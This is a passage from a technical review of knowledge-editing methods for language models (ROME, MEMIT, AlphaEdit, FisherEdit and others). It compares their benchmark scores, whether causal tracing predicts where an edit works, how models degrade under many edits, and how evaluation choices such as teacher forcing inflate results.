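The older dataset zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions with true answers, such as the year in which the Panzer 58 tank entered service. Its efficacy score is stricter because the new answer must be the model's top choice, not just more probable than one alternative. Its specificity score is a much weaker test because it uses an unrelated question, such as when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, which an edit about a tank is unlikely to affect. All seven editing methods that Meng and colleagues compared scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on specificity, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model.

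### ROME against fine-tuning in 2022

On zsRE, ROME and single-layer fine-tuning had nearly the same efficacy, at 99.8% and 99.6%. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much each weight can change, reached 92.3% efficacy but only 47.2% on paraphrases.

CounterFact showed much larger differences. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
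|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning carried the new answer over to paraphrases but also to other subjects. Constraining the fine-tuning protected other subjects, but the edit then failed on about half the paraphrases. ROME did well on both, losing 2.7 points of specificity relative to the unedited model. The contrast was sharper in GPT-J, where specificity was 10.3% after fine-tuning and 78.9% after ROME, compared with 83.0% in the unedited model.

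Fifteen volunteers also compared texts written after 50 edits. They chose the ROME text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose the text from constrained fine-tuning. They also found the ROME text somewhat less fluent, which had not shown up in the automatic measure of fluency.

These results explain why ROME attracted so much attention, but they are a poor guide to what fine-tuning can do now. The fine-tuning in these tests adjusted one layer, on one sentence, for at most 25 steps. ROME used random texts to make the edit robust, a penalty for changing the subject's nature, and statistics from 100,000 other keys. Adding paraphrases and unrelated text to the fine-tuning data would have provided comparable help.

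Knowledge Neurons is based on the view that single neurons hold facts. It picks out neurons that seem to matter for a fact and changes their weights. It had the lowest efficacy and generalization of the editing methods in the table, and its efficacy was only 6.5 points higher than with no edit. This is evidence against this way of finding and changing neurons, but only weak evidence against the idea that single neurons hold facts.

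### Learned editors and side memories

While ROME computes an edit from a formula, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) trains a second network to produce the edit. This network receives the gradient for the new fact, which is the change that one step of fine-tuning would make, and converts it into a better change to the weights. After hours or days of training, it produces an edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with ROME's two seconds.

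What the second network learns depends on its training examples. A version of MEND trained on zsRE got 99.3% of zsRE paraphrases right, more than ROME did. The version trained on CounterFact also generalized well to paraphrases, but in 94.5% of the specificity prompts it left the new answer more probable than the true one. It had apparently learned to promote the new answer for any similar prompt.

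Other methods leave the original weights alone and add a side memory:

- SERAC keeps new facts in a separate store. A classifier checks whether a prompt concerns one of them, and if it does, a small second model answers instead of the original.
- GRACE stores activations from one layer together with replacement outputs. It uses a replacement when a new activation is close enough to a stored one.
- WISE edits a copy of one MLP layer's weights and sends each prompt through either the copy or the original.

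These methods confine an edit to the prompts that trigger it, and an operator can remove the edit later. They fail when the trigger misses a reworded prompt, so the model gives the old answer, or when it is so broad that unrelated prompts get the new one. They also leave the learned association intact in the original weights, so their success is evidence that a system's answer can change, but not that the association itself can be rewritten.

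### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. When they tried edits at every layer and at several token positions in GPT-2 XL, edits at the subject's last token worked best. Generalization peaked at layer 18, within the range where causal tracing had found strong effects. But the editing and tracing results were both averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there.

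Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They selected 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. For many facts, the effect was strongest well outside the layers that editing methods usually change, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

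They then edited each fact separately at nine different layers and measured success as

rewrite score = (*P*(new answer after) − *P*(new answer before)) / (1 − *P*(new answer before))

A rewrite score of 1 means the edit raised the new answer's probability as much as possible. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

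The table shows how much of the variation in edit success Hase and colleagues could explain by the choice of layer, by the tracing effect, and by the two together. The fine-tuning results are for constrained fine-tuning applied to five layers at once.

| Edit and measure | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, new answer | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| ROME, new answer on paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
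| ROME, erasing the true answer | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, new answer | 77.5% | 5.5% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuning, true answer despite a noisy subject | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation must come from failures there. The 94.7% in the first row therefore doesn't show that an editor has to choose the layer carefully. Tracing also had little left to predict, because nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded.

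The paraphrase scores are a better test, since the choice of layer leaves most of their variation unexplained. Tracing explained only 2.4 percentage points more of it. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE and for a localization method that sets activations to zero, so the finding probably doesn't depend on one choice of model or measure. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where location should matter most.

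Hase and colleagues suspected that replacing a fact might be the wrong task to compare with tracing, which measures how a model recovers a true answer. So they tried other tasks, including erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and forcing the model to produce it when noise hid the subject. The last task has no practical use, but it copies the conditions of causal tracing almost exactly. Even on that task, tracing added at most 3.2 points.

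### What the near-zero correlation rules out

The result refutes the advice to trace a fact and then edit it at the layer where the tracing effect is strongest. It also weakens a common argument in interpretability research, in which someone claims that a component holds a behaviour, edits the component, and takes the resulting change as confirmation. If edits succeed almost equally well at layers with no tracing effect, a successful edit at a traced layer is only weak evidence that the layer holds the fact.

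It does not show that ROME fails, or that every location is equally good. The subject's last token is still a better target than other tokens on average, and MLP layers seem to be better targets than attention. When Meng and colleagues edited attention weights to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 XL repeated the new fact when given the original prompt, but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?" it still described a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it wrote that the tower was the symbol of Rome. Hase and colleagues accept these findings about tokens and layers, though they note that nobody had checked the one about tokens for individual facts.

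The result also does not settle where facts are stored, because two explanations predict a correlation near zero. Tracing may find the layers that store a fact, while edits to other layers override them. Or it may find the layers that information about the subject passes through, rather than where the fact is stored.

Unstable measurements could also explain some of it. Benz and colleagues traced the same facts in different wordings. For the Eiffel Tower, the strongest layer was 16, 12 or 20 depending on the sentence, and for the Space Needle it was 18 or 14. These are five prompts in one model, so they don't show how common the problem is. But a measure that moves by several layers when the wording changes will correlate weakly with anything. It would also be a poor guide for editing, since an edit changes one fixed layer and has to work for every wording.

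### How an edit can succeed in the "wrong" layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because the final margin between two answers depends on the sum of what all the layers add to the residual stream. If several layers together favour "Seattle" by 4.5 nats, an edit to one layer that adds 10 nats towards "Paris" makes "Paris" the more likely answer, even if that layer contributed nothing to "Seattle" before. ROME searches for a value that has this effect, without needing to find or remove the old contributions.

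Hase and colleagues find their own explanation surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually makes it perform much worse, which suggests that it matters where information enters. They left the explanation for others to test.

Benz and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 XL. Before editing, the model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When they converted the residual stream into vocabulary scores at each layer, the first sign of this answer appeared at layer 39, where "Cape" entered the top ten, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24, 18 layers earlier than "South" had. If ROME had replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. The edit therefore looks more like an override than a replacement, though one example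 can't establish a general pattern.

If edits work this way, other components can still support the old answer. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, concludes that changing MLP weights alone is not enough, which agrees with the evidence that some attention heads store facts in their own weights.

### Later tests of location

In a follow-up, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness, a general trait rather than a single fact, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They began with an existing method that finds the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The usual interpretation would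 be that the 16 selected heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with the best intervention they could find for each set of heads, using an optimization method designed for training models on preferences. Both the chosen heads and the random ones now performed about as well as training all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

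The first comparison had seemed to confirm the location only because the fixed vectors suited the chosen heads. An optimized intervention can steer a model from many places, including some that normally contribute little to the behaviour. The experiment gives no direct evidence about facts, and it changed attention heads, whereas ROME changes an MLP layer. But the same objection applies to ROME, because it also optimizes its value for whichever layer the editor picks.

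The location of an edit still has some effect, however. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model with neither attention heads nor separate MLP layers. Each Mamba block has three large matrices that an editor could change instead. On 2,000 CounterFact records, edits to any of the three worked across a range of early and middle layers. For two of the matrices, generalization dropped after about layer 43, close to where the effects measured by tracing at the subject's last token also faded.

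Tracing narrowed the search but was less helpful for choosing among the matrices, so Sharma and colleagues had to try edits to find the best target. One matrix, which controls a gate, looked promising because its effects were concentrated at the subject's last token, as those of MLP layers are in transformers. But edits to it suddenly became less effective at some middle layers. Editing the block's output matrix gave the best results overall.

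Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether the layers with strong tracing effects are also the best layers to edit in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. These models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success matched closely across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing effects had faded.

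A fault in tracing is unlikely to explain the result for Dream, since two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing almost perfectly in that model. LLaDA's 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages for each layer, taken from separate sets of facts, and so can't show whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit it. In both models, as in ordinary transformers, the best position for an edit was the subject's last token.

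A good location did not guarantee a successful edit. LLaDA produced the full new answer after 59.5% of edits when the answer had two tokens, and after 26.5% when it had four. Park and Jo traced the failures to the choice of *v*∗. The editing method had optimized it with every answer token blank, but when LLaDA writes an answer, it fills in some tokens before others. Including these partly filled states in the optimization restored much of the lost performance without changing the location of the edit.

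They chose the layers for their main experiments by trying every group of four neighbouring layers on 500 facts. The best group was layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3 8B and layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5 7B, so a setting that suits one model may not suit another. The best layer also depends on what the editor wants to protect. Hase and colleagues measured how well edited models still predicted general descriptions of the subject. Editing later layers usually gave better results on this measure, while earlier layers tended to do better on most other scores.

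Finer methods of localization may yet prove more useful than tracing whole layers. Hase and colleagues tested only layers, so their result doesn't rule this out. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes an editor that selects individual neurons for each fact. On a set of counterfactual edits based on Wikidata, it scored best among the locate-then-edit methods compared, both for edit success and for leaving other facts unchanged, though with some loss of fluency. Showing that the location itself is responsible would require the same editor to do clearly worse with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons and an update optimized for them, a test that the 16 attention heads failed.

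## What happens to the rest of the model as edits accumulate

The side effects of a single ROME edit are usually small, but later edits add to them. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly and found that it worked well for 10 facts but was already deteriorating at 32.

### MEMIT: one calculation for a whole batch

Their alternative, MEMIT, solves for many facts together. Let the columns of *K*₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of *V*₁ the values they should return, while *K* and *V* hold the pairs the matrix already stores. MEMIT chooses the new matrix *W*′ to minimize

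‖*W*′*K* − *V*‖² + ‖*W*′*K*₁ − *V*₁‖²

Setting the slope to zero gives

*W*′(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ) = *VK*ᵀ + *V*₁*K*₁ᵀ

The old matrix satisfies *WC* = *VK*ᵀ, so subtracting *W*(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ) from both sides leaves

*W*′ − *W* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where *R* = *V*₁ − *WK*₁

*R* is the gap between the target values and the values the matrix currently returns. As with ROME, the editor estimates *C* from a sample of ordinary text. A multiplier, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old pairs get relative to the new ones.

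ROME forces the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT allows some error there and minimizes it together with the errors on the other keys. In the example with stored keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), ROME made (1, 0) return (0, 1). The MEMIT formula makes it return only (0.6, 0.4), but the output for (0, 1) moves less than half as far, to (0.2, 0.8) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a vector at layer 8 that makes the new answer likely. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after each step because changing one layer alters the keys in the next.

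Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. The fluency score falls when a model's text becomes repetitive.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

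On these two-way comparisons, a model that had lost all its facts would score about 50% on everything, as ROME did. MEND kept its high specificity by barely changing the model. MEMIT lost about 10 points of specificity and took 7.4 hours, or 2.7 seconds per fact. But it inserted all 10,000 facts in a single batch, whereas keeping a model current requires new updates as facts change.

### AlphaEdit: keeping updates out of the way

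MEMIT trades errors on old facts against errors on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the trade by limiting each update to directions that other facts don't use. Let *K*₀ hold the keys to preserve. AlphaEdit builds a projection matrix *P* that removes from any vector the part lying in the directions those keys occupy, so that *PK*₀ = 0. If the editor multiplies an update Δ by *P* before adding it, then

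(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀ + Δ(*PK*₀) = *WK*₀

The preserved keys return exactly what they did before, however large Δ is. The projection restricts directions in this sense, and the set of directions it leaves open is the null space of the preserved keys. The full update is

*RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

Here *K*ₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit is also designed to protect, and the identity matrix *I* comes from a penalty on the size of the update.

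The guarantee covers only the keys in *K*₀, and nobody has a complete list of a model's facts. Fang and colleagues, like MEMIT, use keys from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia triples. Suppose the editor in the small example had sampled only the key (0, 1). Leaving aside the size penalty, AlphaEdit could make (1, 0) return (0, 1) without changing the output for (0, 1). But the output for the unsampled key (1, 1) would move by (−1, 1), twice as far as under ROME.

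A larger sample can instead leave no room for edits. If it contained both (0, 1) and (1, 1), the preserved keys would span the whole plane and *P* would be zero. Real keys come close to this because there are so many that hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01. The update times *K*₀ is then small but not zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes the projector as only approximate for this reason and credits another method, BetaEdit, with measuring how this leakage accumulates.

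AlphaEdit nevertheless did much better than its predecessors. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, it scored 98.9% on efficacy, 94.2% on generalization and 67.9% on specificity, compared with 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. On six tests of general language ability, the model edited with AlphaEdit kept its original scores through 3,000 edits, while models edited with the other methods scored close to zero by 2,000. Specificity was still 21.6 points lower than in the unedited model, so AlphaEdit did not protect many neighbouring facts.

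### Is it the projection that protects the model?

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the projector for Llama 3 8B was almost the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Only a few dozen directions exceeded the cut-off. Switching the projection off barely changed efficacy, generalization and specificity in most settings, but all three changed greatly when they kept the projection and varied the weight on the size penalty from 0.00001 to 10.

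They also lowered the cut-off so that the projection removed more directions. Specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply, because the directions that other facts use also carry information the edit needs. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, also found that AlphaEdit protects fewer than 20 of more than 10,000 dimensions. AlphaEdit does score well, but this seems to be mostly because it keeps updates small.

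### How edited models break down

A single edit can ruin a model, as happened with the ROME edit that changed China's location to Antarctica. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls such cases "disabling edits". In the paper's tests, which edited GPT-J one CounterFact fact at a time, specificity declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT. The model forgot about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

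*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how editing facts affects a model's general knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and safety. Most methods preserved the scores of Llama 2 7B for fewer than 20 edits. Knowledge Neurons ruined the model in fewer than ten, while PMET, which is closely related to MEMIT, preserved its scores for hundreds. After 10,000 edits made one at a time, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Larger Pythia models declined more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT. The study did not test AlphaEdit, which appeared the same month, so the limit it found of a few dozen edits applies to an earlier generation of methods.

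The edited weights grow before the model breaks down. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) tracked the norm of an edited matrix in Llama 2 7B. The norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Under MEMIT, it rose from 116.6 to 121.7 over the first 100 edits, then to 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. Under ROME, it had already reached 269.5 after 100 edits.

Li and Chu found that the vectors MEMIT computes for different facts resemble one another, so the updates are less likely to cancel each other out than if they pointed in unrelated directions. They also found that discarding 80% of the entries in an update did not hurt the edits and reduced interference over a run of 500. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. Early edits changed different weights, but later ones kept changing the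 same small set, mostly in the same direction.

AlphaEdit delays the breakdown. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced its main scores at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
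| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits all four models scored at about chance level. The GPT-J row is hard to believe, both because 5,000 further edits should not repair a badly damaged model and because GPT-J's general language scores declined only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artifact. The damage to Llama 3 8B is better supported because it also appeared in other tests. By 10,000 edits its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

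AlphaEdit's results on newer models were uneven. Qwen2.5 3B reached 99.8% efficacy after 2,000 edits and lost only 4 points of specificity. Efficacy on Gemma 2 2B was 45.3%, perhaps because that model rescales the output of each MLP layer, which AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 already gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability when only one was correct, so the test may not have been working.

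### Ten thousand edits, or ten thousand updates?

Ten thousand edits can be made in a single update to the weights or in ten thousand separate ones. MEMIT's good result came from a single batch, and AlphaEdit's 2,000 edits took 20 updates. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead applied each fact separately to Llama 3 8B. Both methods failed after about 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000.

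They explain the gap by how far the weights can drift. Suppose that no key is longer than *a* and no column of *R* longer than *b*. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, and let α be a minimum for how much the keys use every direction. After *t* single edits, the norm of the matrix can exceed its original value by at most:

| Way of editing | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| Ignore earlier edits | *bt* / (2√μ) |
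| Protect the keys of earlier edits | (*ab*/α)(1 + log *t*) |
| Match a single batch at every step | *ab*/α |

An editor that ignores earlier edits computes each update as though it were the first. In the worst case, all the updates are equally large and change the weights in the same direction, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits, *t*. An editor that protects earlier keys adds a term to the matrix it inverts after each edit, which limits update number *t* to roughly 1/*t* the size of the first. The total change then grows at most like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*, or about log *t*.

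The third way, Liu and colleagues' own, keeps running totals of the keys and residuals, which it always computes from the original model. It uses these totals to update the weights to what they would be if all the facts so far had been edited in one batch. Apart from rounding errors, the match is exact when the method edits one layer, or several layers with separate objectives.

These formulas are ceilings, so a model's weights may grow less than they allow. They also assume that *a* and *b* stay fixed, which seems not to hold in a collapse. Li and Chu's matrix grew by 5 units in 100 edits and by about 6,200 in the next 400, which is far from linear. Gu and colleagues suggest that growth causes further growth, because each new update depends on activations in a model that earlier updates have already distorted. Liu and colleagues accept that their limits can rise with the weights near collapse.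 The constant ceiling could also be high, because it is divided by α, which may be small given that AlphaEdit's projector shows that the sampled keys barely use most directions.

### The collapse hypothesis

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, trace the damage to the shape of a model's internal representations. Hidden vectors vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, a condition they call dimensional collapse. If σₖ is the singular value that measures variation along direction *k* in a sample of *n* vectors, the usual size of the signal there is σₖ/√*n*. When an edit moves a vector by *c*ₖ along that direction,

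relative change = √*n* |*c*ₖ| / σₖ

A relative change of 1 means the edit moved the vector as far as it normally varies. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the singular values run from 302.6 down to 0.00000755. Relative to the usual signal, the same absolute movement is therefore 40 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest.

The argument rests on three assumptions: the singular values are this uneven, each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and the directions stay the same from one edit to the next. Under these assumptions, if *T* edits all push in the same direction, the relative change grows *T*-fold. Ren and colleagues' measurements show that the weak directions drift quickly, so the last assumption holds only for short runs of edits. They argue that this drift makes the problem worse.

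After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the largest relative changes were in the weakest directions, those with the smallest singular values. But dividing by such small values makes this almost inevitable, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that those directions carry any meaning. The smallest values may also be partly rounding error, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits. "Collapse" is also a strong word for a layer with 3,099 effective dimensions out of 4,096, though the last layer in their table has only 1,023.

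The evidence for a link to behaviour is a set of correlations between relative change and editing scores. The rank correlation between relative change and reliability (the share of edits the model still gets right) was −0.96 with MEMIT, −0.86 with ROME and −0.20 with AlphaEdit. None of AlphaEdit's four correlations was statistically significant. The reported significance levels imply only nine measurements per method. Distortion and failure both increase as edits accumulate, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

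*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) instead locates the main failure in the dominant directions of the weight matrices. Both accounts could be right, because hidden vectors and weights are different objects.

Ren and colleagues conclude that editing weights consistently damages core abilities. Their results for mathematical reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B mostly support this. MEND reduced accuracy to zero after 10 edits. ROME lowered it by 2.7 points after 10 edits and eliminated nearly all of it after 100. With AlphaEdit, however, accuracy stayed close to the original after 100 edits. They describe their theory as a falsifiable hypothesis, and it explains the AlphaEdit results least well.

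### Can a single edit do hidden damage?

Gu and colleagues argue that interference starts with the first edit and that the usual scores don't detect it. In their example, an edit caused a model to answer that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. The specificity score was perfect, but when asked whether Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry had ever changed teams, the edited model wrote that Curry had won the 2019 championship with the Toronto Raptors.

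Their analysis assumes that the fact lies in the edited MLP layer and that the update has the form *AB*ᵀ, as least-squares updates do. For a protected input *z*, the output then changes by

*A*(*B*ᵀ*z*)

This is certain to be zero only if *z* is at right angles to every column of *B*, which is unlikely for related facts. Gu and colleagues go further and claim that an editor can't fully make the edit and fully preserve other facts unless the protected keys lie along the same line as the edited key. They reason that the gradients of the two goals can't cancel otherwise.

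The claim is too strong. The gradients don't have to cancel, because both can be zero. Some matrix makes them both zero whenever the edited key is not a linear combination of the protected keys. For example, an edit to the key (1, 0) can leave the output for (0, 1) unchanged. Interference becomes unavoidable when the protected keys span the space, and a model with a huge number of overlapping facts is probably close to that point.

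They ran three experiments to support the theory, mainly on Llama 2 7B:

- They removed ROME's penalty for changing what the subject is. Success on ZsRE went from 96.22% to 96.20% and specificity from 98.39% to 98.28%. Either the penalty does little for a single edit or the scores can't detect what it does.
- They measured the vectors MEMIT computes over a run of edits. The average norm grew far past 64, a typical value for activations in a healthy model.
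- They added a penalty to ROME that protected five unrelated entities. As they increased its weight, the optimization needed up to 371 steps instead of 21, and above a weight of 0.05 it did not finish within 1,000.

Five entities cannot fill a space of 11,008 dimensions, so the third result reveals a conflict in this particular optimization, not a mathematical limit.

To detect hidden damage, Gu and colleagues asked each question in several wordings, sampled several answers to each, and measured how much the answers varied. This uncertainty rose after editing in every combination of method, model and dataset they tested. The increase was 12% to 86% for least-squares methods and 16% to 79% for IKE, a method that puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Inconsistency is a fault, but because it also rose when the weights hadn't changed, it isn't by itself evidence of damaged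 weights.

Human ratings gave mixed support. ROME increased uncertainty the most (54%), but average ratings fell slightly more with MEMIT (0.68 points on a five-point scale) than with ROME (0.60). Average ratings before editing also ranged from 2.8 to 3.8 across methods, although they should have been the same because the model had not yet been edited.

### Methods that keep general scores

FisherEdit, the method Yang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, starts from their finding that AlphaEdit works mainly by limiting the size of updates. It limits some weights more than others, by choosing the update Δ that minimizes

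‖Δ*K*₁ − *R*‖² + ‖Δ*K*ₚ‖² + λ Σ *F*ᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²

The first term fits the new facts and the second protects earlier edits. In the third, *F*ᵢⱼ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to one weight. Yang and colleagues estimate it once, before editing, by running the model on 1,000 MMLU questions and averaging the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. For small updates, half the sum approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit, so the third term penalises changes in behaviour, not just in weights.

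After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, FisherEdit scored 99.9% on efficacy, 90.9% on generalization and 75.7% on specificity. AlphaEdit was close behind, at 99.8%, 90.2% and 73.3%. Giving every weight the same *F* barely changed efficacy and generalization but cut specificity to 72.2%, so the sensitivity measure adds a few points of specificity over a plain size penalty.

The bigger difference was in general ability. The model edited with FisherEdit stayed stable on six tests, including programming, following instructions and graduate-level science questions, while the one edited with AlphaEdit got worse at programming and science. With FisherEdit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. This is good evidence that a run of weight edits doesn't have to wreck a model. But 1,000 edits is a third of the range over which AlphaEdit had looked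 stable in its original tests, and AlphaEdit collapsed only in longer runs. FisherEdit's editing scores are also based on comparing the probabilities of answers, and editing methods tend to score lower when the model has to generate the answers. AlphaEdit's reliability on ZsRE, for example, was 69.5% in Ren and colleagues' test of generated answers.

Liu and colleagues tested a longer run. They used the batch-matching version of MEMIT to edit Qwen3 8B 10,000 times, one fact at a time:

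| CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | MMLU | Sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 |

The general scores barely changed, and the norm of the most affected matrix rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, a much smaller increase than under ordinary MEMIT. The efficacy measure here is also stricter than in the original CounterFact test, because the new answer has to be the model's top choice.

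Specificity is the weak point, at 11.3%. Liu and colleagues define it as keeping the original output on unrelated prompts, so this score would mean that the model had changed its answers to almost nine in ten of those prompts within the first 1,000 edits. Their table doesn't include a score for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of this is due to a strict test. MMLU and sentiment questions would not reveal such a loss, because few of them depend on the particular facts neighboring an edited one.

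## Whether an edited model has taken in the new fact and lost the old one

An edited model can keep its general scores and do almost perfectly on tests of the edits, yet still give the old answer in ordinary use. Much of this gap between test results and ordinary use comes from how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Suppose someone tries to edit a model so that it says the Space Needle is in San Diego, an answer with two tokens, "San" and "Diego". After the edit, the model gives "Seattle" a hypothetical probability of 0.55 and "San" 0.35. When it generates the answer itself, it picks the likelier token and answers "Seattle", so the edit has failed.

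Many evaluations instead use teacher forcing, in which the scorer gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens, regardless of what the model would have written. Here the scorer marks the model's first token as wrong, inserts "San" and checks the next token. "Diego" is easy to guess after "San", so the model scores 50% for an answer it would never have produced.

These evaluations also cut the output to the length of the target. A stronger edit might make the model write "San Diego San Diego San Diego", or "San Diego, a short walk from Seattle's Pike Place Market". Both outputs get 100%, because the evaluations score only the first two tokens.

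Even an unedited model scores higher with teacher forcing. When Gu and colleagues scored the unedited Llama 3 8B against the new answers in their ZsRE test, it got 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without. After editing with AlphaEdit, the scores were 96.2% and 78.0%. With UltraEdit, the method that produced the 2.95-nat margin, they were 89.9% and 58.5%.

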